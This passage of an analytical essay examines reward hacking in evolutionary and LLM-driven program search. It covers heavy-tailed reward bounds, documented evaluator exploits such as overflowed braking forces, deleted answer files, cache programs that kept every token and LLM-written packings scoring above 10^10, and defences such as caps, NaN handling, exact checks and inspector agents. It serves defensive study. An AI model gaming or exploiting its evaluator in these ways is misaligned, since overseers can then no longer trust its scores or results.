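*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio before taking the logarithm, so a rare output that becomes thousands of times as common has much more influence.

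Limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence blocks the construction of Kwa and colleagues. With the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.36 to 0.013 but raises the order-2 Rényi divergence from 2.3 to 6.8. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for any distribution whose tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. Student's t-distribution has a heavier tail than that, but its variance is finite, so an elementary inequality still gives a limit for order 2. If the Rényi divergence is D, the average reward can rise by at most the standard deviation times √(e^D − 1), which is about 2.3 for D = 1. This guarantee doesn't cover infinite scores either, because their variance isn't finite.

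They tested the idea by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with one reward model and judging the results with a stronger one. Reward models usually look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. The two reward models' scores stopped rising together under the KL penalty, but agreed more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties. The experiment supports the theory of how the penalties behave, but it isn't evidence that heavy tails occur in ordinary training.

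Raising rewards to a power doesn't change their order, so a tournament in an evolutionary search would pick the same parents before and after the change, however heavy the tail of the reward distribution becomes.

Zhang and colleagues show that when the best of n outputs is chosen, the expected reward grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from 1,000 outputs to a million multiplies this bound by about four. They take this as a sign that best-of-n selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. The bound limits the size of the reward, but it doesn't protect the goal. If the errors have such a tail, and are independent of a normally distributed true value, the threshold result of Kwa and colleagues still applies, and the winner's true value falls back towards the average while its score keeps growing within the bound.

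### The documented cases

The first five cases in this table come from Lehman and colleagues, and the last three from the cheetah study, the AlphaEvolve mathematics study and the comparison of three evolutionary systems.

| Case | Score | Extreme quantity inside the evaluator | Search before it appeared | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft braking | nearly perfect, on a bounded scale | force | "almost immediately" | exceedingly poor |
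| Five-in-a-row | ordinary count of wins | coordinates of the move | not stated | a wasted opening move |
| Carbon atoms | very low energy | atoms at zero distance | not stated | physically impossible |
| Twitching swimmers | unrealistic speed | simulated energy | not stated | useless in real water |
| Deleted answer files | perfect, on a bounded scale | none | several generations | program still broken |
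| Simulated cheetah | about ten times the score with expert settings | accelerations, after the score was already high | not stated | fast, but cartwheeling |
| Overlapping functions | "impossibly high" | none | found every time | at most 0.411, the proven limit |
| Transaction schedule | 4.9 times the best full schedule | none | 2 of 40 runs | 3 of 300 transactions |

The score was extreme and had no fixed limit in only four of the eight cases: the carbon atoms, the swimmers, the cheetah and the overlapping functions. In the aircraft-braking and five-in-a-row cases, only a quantity inside the evaluator was extreme, and the score looked like that of a very good candidate. The theorems about heavy-tailed scores therefore don't apply to the aircraft case, the best-known overflow. The model with a rare flaw does apply to it, because that model requires only that the false score beat the legitimate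 ones.

A proper test of the theory would need the true value at several sizes of search, which none of these accounts records. If errors grow with search effort, the gap between score and true value should widen gradually, whereas if there is a separate flaw, the score should jump at an unpredictable moment. The reports that mention timing fit a jump better, since the perfect scores after the file deletion appeared "suddenly and strangely". However, sudden cases also make better stories, so they may be reported more often.

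Only the transaction schedule gives a usable rate. AdaEvolve found the single-transaction trick twice in 8,000 rounds, or about once every 4,000. If every round had the same chance, a run of 1,000 rounds would find it about 22% of the time. With only two successes the estimate is very rough, and anything from one in 1,000 to one in 33,000 would be plausible. The rounds also weren't independent, because leaving out even one transaction can shorten a schedule, which could have led a search towards the trick step by step.

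### Why the braking exploit appeared so early

In the normal model, a thousandfold increase in search raises the gap between score and true value by only about half, from 2.3 to 3.4. The model doesn't explain why the braking exploit appeared almost immediately.

Heavy-tailed errors would fit better, because the best score among even 1,000 candidates would then be misleading. But a heavy-tailed score would keep rising as the search continued, whereas an exploit on Feldt's published scale would reach the best possible score, zero, in one step.

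A common flaw explains the timing more simply. The table uses the published population of 1,000, since the 1997 settings are unknown.

| How common the flaw is | Chance that it appears in the first 1,000 programs | Chance that it appears in 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

If "almost immediately" means the first generation, the account is about 63 times as likely if one program in 1,000 exploits the flaw as it is if one in 100,000 does. If it means the first ten generations, the account is still about ten times as likely. These figures treat the programs as independent, which is reasonable for a random starting population but less so for later generations.

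A flaw this common is plausible in the simulator, because a random program could request an absurd pressure in many ways. Evolution probably could not reach the exploit gradually, because under the published penalties braking harder worsens a program's score until the arithmetic fails.

This doesn't show that evaluator flaws are usually common, because late exploits are easier to mistake for successes and early ones are probably over-represented in the stories.

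Common flaws are also the easiest to find before the search starts. If one random program in 1,000 triggers a flaw, a researcher who scores 3,000 random programs and inspects the highest-scoring ones has a 95% chance of seeing it. If only one in 100,000 triggers it, the researcher would need to score about 300,000 programs for the same chance.

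## Evidence from repairs: limits on scores and safe handling of failures

When researchers discover a flaw, they usually repair the evaluator and score the candidates again. If a false score disappears after one change, it must have depended on what they changed. The clearest numbers come from Poudel and colleagues, whose search for cache policies had rewarded programs that discarded nothing.

Two of the four runs in one batch produced programs that scored 95.6 on the full test, against 95.7 for a model with its whole cache. The team thought this was suspiciously close, and found that both programs were keeping every token. They restored the missing slice in both, made the evaluator check the length of the list, and scored them again. One got 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best existing method got 70.6. The exploit had given an ordinary program and a very poor one the same score, so selection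 could not have favored the better one.

The exploit returned at round 1,264 of a later 1,500-round run, when a mutation removed the same slice from code that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce those comments, and its default prompt did not mention them to the language model. The new program displaced a legitimate one from round 1,073. Poudel and colleagues blame both failures on an output check that the evaluator did not enforce, so the length check from the first repair was apparently not active in the later run.

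Lehman and colleagues describe a repair that failed. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

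Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. The change had removed the dependence on fixed inputs, but Ofria was still judging an organism's whole life by one short test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

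### Caps on scores

An upper limit on the score is the simplest protection against infinite scores. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a similar protection in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to write each new program. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, and in some runs the best score was above 10¹⁰.

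The radii of 26 circles packed in a unit square can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1 and, for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the search had finished. The best remaining score was 2.63599, about the level of the best known packings.

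Discarding an impossible score is much better than clipping it to the limit, because a false score clipped to 3 is still higher than 2.636. Clipping reduces the false score's lead, but the size of the lead hardly matters because Vesper usually picks parents from the top 20% of programs.

A cap also does not catch false scores below it. In this case, a false packing could score 9% above the best real one without exceeding 2.88. A cap can't catch a false perfect score either, because the best possible score is always within the limit. The zero penalty in the braking simulator and the 95.6 in the cache experiment would both have passed.

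### Crashes and NaN as the worst result

Ishibashi and colleagues don't describe the programs that scored above 10¹⁰, but NaN offers one easy route to such a score. Suppose the evaluator rejects a packing if two circles overlap, and a program returns NaN for the positions of its circles. The distance between any two centres is then NaN, and the result depends on how the programmer wrote the check:

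```python
if distance < r1 + r2:           # NaN passes
    reject()

if not (distance >= r1 + r2):    # NaN fails
    reject()
```

The first version rejects a solution only if it detects an overlap. It detects none here, so the program can report any radii. The second version accepts a solution only if it confirms that the circles don't overlap. The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

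The general rule is to give any candidate that crashes, runs out of time or returns NaN the worst possible result. This would have removed the false passes in program repair, where a crash counted as success. It also penalizes the many candidates that fail because of ordinary programming mistakes, even though some may be based on good ideas. *SpecEvo* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system that uses language models, lists the reasons for rejecting candidates on a load-balancing task. The most common was an index beyond the end of an array, followed by exceeding the time limit and returning an array of the wrong shape.

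SpecEvo reduces this problem by giving the language model advice drawn from the evaluator's rules. For a circle-packing task, the advice includes keeping every radius above a small positive limit, to avoid division by zero and invalid square roots, and making sure no value is missing or infinite. The evaluator can then stay strict while fewer legitimate candidates fail.

Candidates that fail at only some test points are harder to score. Suppose a search scores formulas by their average error at 100 points and counts each NaN as an error of 100. A formula whose real error at some point is 500 would gain by returning NaN there. Counting NaN as an infinite error prevents this, but a formula that fails at one point then ties with one that fails at all 100. Ranking formulas first by the number of failures and then by average error solves both problems, although a useless formula that never fails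 would still beat an excellent one that fails once.

Leaving failed points out of the average is worse than any of these, because a formula could return NaN wherever the task is hard and be scored only where it does well. *Nondegeneracy of the Sadovskii vortex* (2026), a computer-assisted proof about fluid flow, has a sensible rule for this. Any calculation that meets a non-finite value or a forbidden division is rejected "rather than silently discarded". The program also rejects calculations that don't cover the whole range the proof needs.

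However, giving failures the worst possible score doesn't guide the search toward better solutions. In their problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted how many cylinders touched and scored illegal arrangements as minus infinity. They report that a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

Some evaluators keep a numerically unstable candidate but subtract a penalty from its score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example of an AlphaEvolve evaluator that rejects malformed outputs but may subtract only a small penalty for numerical instability. A penalty of 0.001 removes the advantage of an unstable solution that gains 0.0005, but it barely affects one that gains 10¹⁰. A fixed penalty works only when the possible false gain has a known limit.

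### Exact and interval arithmetic

Exact arithmetic removes overflow, rounding and tolerances, but it is slow, so researchers tend to search with ordinary floating-point numbers and save exact arithmetic for the final answer. In *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026), a numerical search may propose the objects that a proof needs, but a separate program accepts or rejects them using only whole numbers and fractions.

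To check that a/b is at most c/d, for example, where b and d are positive, the program checks that ad is at most bc, which avoids division. It replaces each square root with a lower and an upper bound. To bound √2 to three decimal places, it finds the largest whole number whose square is at most 2,000,000, which is 1,414, so √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. It divides by an interval only after confirming that the interval excludes zero, the same condition that protects evolved formulas from singularities.

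Exact checks also avoid rejecting valid solutions. For example, two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 whose centres are at 0.2 and 0.5 on a horizontal line touch without overlapping. In double precision, however, 0.1 + 0.2 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ larger than 0.3, so a floating-point check with no tolerance reports an overlap. With fractions, the sum of the radii and the distance between the centres are both exactly 3/10.

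This is why many evaluators allow a tolerance, which varies between systems even for the same packing task. According to *ThetaEvolve*, OpenEvolve tolerates errors of 10⁻⁶, the similar system ShinkaEvolve 10⁻⁷ and AlphaEvolve none. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) itself gives 10⁻⁶ for its main run. It also reports that the team repaired the result by reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸, which was enough to pass AlphaEvolve's exact check and lowered the sum of the 26 radii from 2.635983099 to 2.635982839.

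The tolerance had contributed about 0.00000026 to the score. The packing beat AlphaEvolve's published one by 0.00012, more than 400 times as much, so the record did not depend on the tolerance. A second search that used the exact check throughout needed more samples and reached a slightly lower score, 2.635978. In this case, searching with a loose check and repairing the winner worked better than using the exact check from the start.

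Making the tolerance smaller is not a reliable fix. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives an example in which an invalid formula for the effect of an intervention is wrong by (1/2)^(r+1), where r is a parameter of the example. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the check accepts the formula from r = 19 onwards, and a smaller tolerance only moves the problem to a larger r. In double precision, the error rounds to zero from r = 1,074 onwards, so even a tolerance of zero would accept the formula.

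Exact arithmetic also doesn't show whether the evaluator measures the right thing. The schedule that omitted 297 of 300 transactions did finish at time 46, and whole-number arithmetic would give the same result. If an energy formula falls to minus infinity, computing it exactly would still give the carbon atoms their false score.

### Second evaluators

A second evaluator can catch some of these mistakes if it works differently from the first. In one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange triangles to cover as little area as possible. They calculated the areas with standard geometry software, then checked them by sampling many points and counting how many fell inside a triangle. A flaw in how the software handles awkward shapes would be unlikely to affect both methods in the same way. However, with a million random points, an estimate of an area of 0.3 is typically off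 by about 0.0005, so sampling would catch a large false gain but miss a small one.

Small cases allow a stronger check. *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026) evolves programs that decide how a transport network handles requests. It treats every program from the language model as untrusted, and compares its results with those of an exact optimiser where the problem is small enough to solve. If a program appears to beat the exact optimum, there must be a flaw in the evaluator or the optimiser. The comparison can't reveal flaws that appear only in large networks, so it may miss overflow, which often needs large numbers.

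Two evaluators also give little protection if they share code, as Feldt's search and his 10,000 test landings did. If the second evaluator's results feed back into selection, the search can adapt to that evaluator too, as Ofria's organisms did to his separate test environment. Using the second evaluator only to check winners, never to choose parents, avoids this problem until researchers start changing the search in response to its results.

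### Agents that inspect candidates

As another safeguard, Vesper has a second language-model agent, the inspector, read each program's code after scoring and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this with a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and a cheaper one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, running each setting twice with the same token budget. In runs without the inspector, they discarded scores above 3 before comparing results.

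| Model writing the programs | Could it consult past trials? | Programs per run without / with inspector | Programs flagged | Best score without inspector | Best score with inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | no | 452 / 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Strong | yes | 742 / 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| Cheap | no | 110 / 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| Cheap | yes | 90 / 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

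With the inspector, the best score was lower in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. The paper's text says that inspection helped the strong model, but its table shows a tie in one setting and a lower score in the other. The inspector also used tokens, so the strong model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the cheap model's lower scores to this overhead. That explanation is weak, since the number of programs fell by only 3% to 8%, and chance differences between pairs of runs could easily account for the gap.

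They had also warned that a single false score could dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. But the strong model's runs without an inspector still found excellent packings, even though they produced scores above 10¹⁰. The exploits may have appeared late, or the coding agents may have written good programs even when they started from a bad one.

A simple cap on the score achieved the same result here with almost no overhead, so the inspector might be more useful where nobody knows an upper limit for the score. The finding that the stronger model produced more exploits is more persuasive, because the cheap model's runs had no flagged programs and no impossible scores.

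The cap and the inspector may both have let through a small false gain. Any score that rounds to 2.63599 is at least 0.000002 above the score of ShinkaEvolve's exact packing. With OpenEvolve's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a program could gain about 0.000013 by enlarging every circle slightly. Ishibashi and colleagues may have found a better packing, but if their evaluator used the same tolerance, all three tied results could include a false gain.

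### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks. The system may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the others. It may ignore a constraint if the penalty for breaking it is too small. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return falsely high scores, and the guide gives floating-point edge cases and leaked test data as examples.

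For the third risk, the guide recommends fixing the random seeds so that evaluation always gives the same result, and testing the winners on held-out data afterwards. Both are sensible against luck and leaked data but do little about floating-point edge cases. An overflow gives the same false score whatever the seed, and it can work just as well on new data if the evaluator is the same. Checking that every value is finite would address overflow more directly.

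The guide also recommends several general checks. The table applies them to cases from this literature, on the assumption that the older programs had equivalent safeguards.

| Recommended check | Would probably have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses the operating system or executes text as code | the deleted answer files | the overflow in the braking simulator |
| Confirm that code outside the editable section is unchanged | the second cache exploit | the schedule with three transactions |
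| Run each program twice on the same input | some of Ofria's organisms that varied their behaviour | any exploit that repeats exactly |
| Be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds | the sorting program that returned an empty list | the cartwheeling cheetah |
| Hide the scoring code from the language model | a program that reads a tolerance and uses it | the far-away opening move |

Hiding the scoring code helps least against a blind search like the one behind the far-away move, which needed only the record of wins.

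### Whether an overflow is only a bug

A sceptic could say that these failures show little about how hard it is to specify a goal, because an overflow is a programming error that produces obviously absurd results and can be fixed with a range check.

In a braking simulator, a huge force has a correct value, and it isn't zero. Storing that value properly removes the exploit, and Feldt's published results are consistent with his having done so. Researchers traced every reported overflow to some part of the software, and the repairs they describe were small. Not every report describes a repair, though. Lehman and colleagues mention none to the tournament programs that ran out of memory, and the researchers whose simulated cheetah broke MuJoCo treated its speed largely as a success.

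The energy formula for carbon is different because it had no agreed correct value at distances where nobody had taken measurements. The physicists working with Punch fixed one impossible arrangement, and the search found another. A range check on the arithmetic would not have helped because the number format was not at fault.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble with creatures he evolved to jump. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which rewarded tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, fell over, and swung the foot of the pole into the air, for a nearly tenfold improvement. With the cache policies and Ofria's organisms, this makes four cases, none of them a true overflow, in which a search exploited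 the evaluator again after a repair. They show that one patch may not be enough, but they don't show how often a patch fails, because nobody has counted the patches that worked the first time.

The claim that people always notice has a more basic weakness, since a collection of anecdotes can't include an exploit that nobody noticed. Dharna and colleagues report that even noticed exploits are seldom formally documented, and most of their accounts were new. That is good evidence of under-reporting, but only for exploits that somebody had already found.

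The best data on unnoticed failures come from Qi and colleagues, who found that 37 published GenProg repairs never produced the correct output on the repairs' own tests. The cause was missing checks rather than overflow, so the figure isn't evidence that hidden overflows are common, but it does show that competent researchers can overlook a broken evaluator.

People may notice false perfect scores less easily than infinite ones, and the cases are consistent with this. A threshold of 3 removed Vesper's scores above 10¹⁰, while Poudel and colleagues had to look at individual tokens to explain a score of 95.6. Feldt's perfect scores raised suspicion mainly because they came so early. But these are only a few examples, and none of the studies measured how often people miss each kind. Researchers could test this directly by planting both kinds of flaw in evaluators, giving the evaluators to colleagues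 who don't know about the flaws, and counting how many of each kind they find.

The theorem about heavy-tailed errors doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires errors that are large and frequent enough, whatever their source. Fixing an overflow removes one source of such errors but leaves any others.
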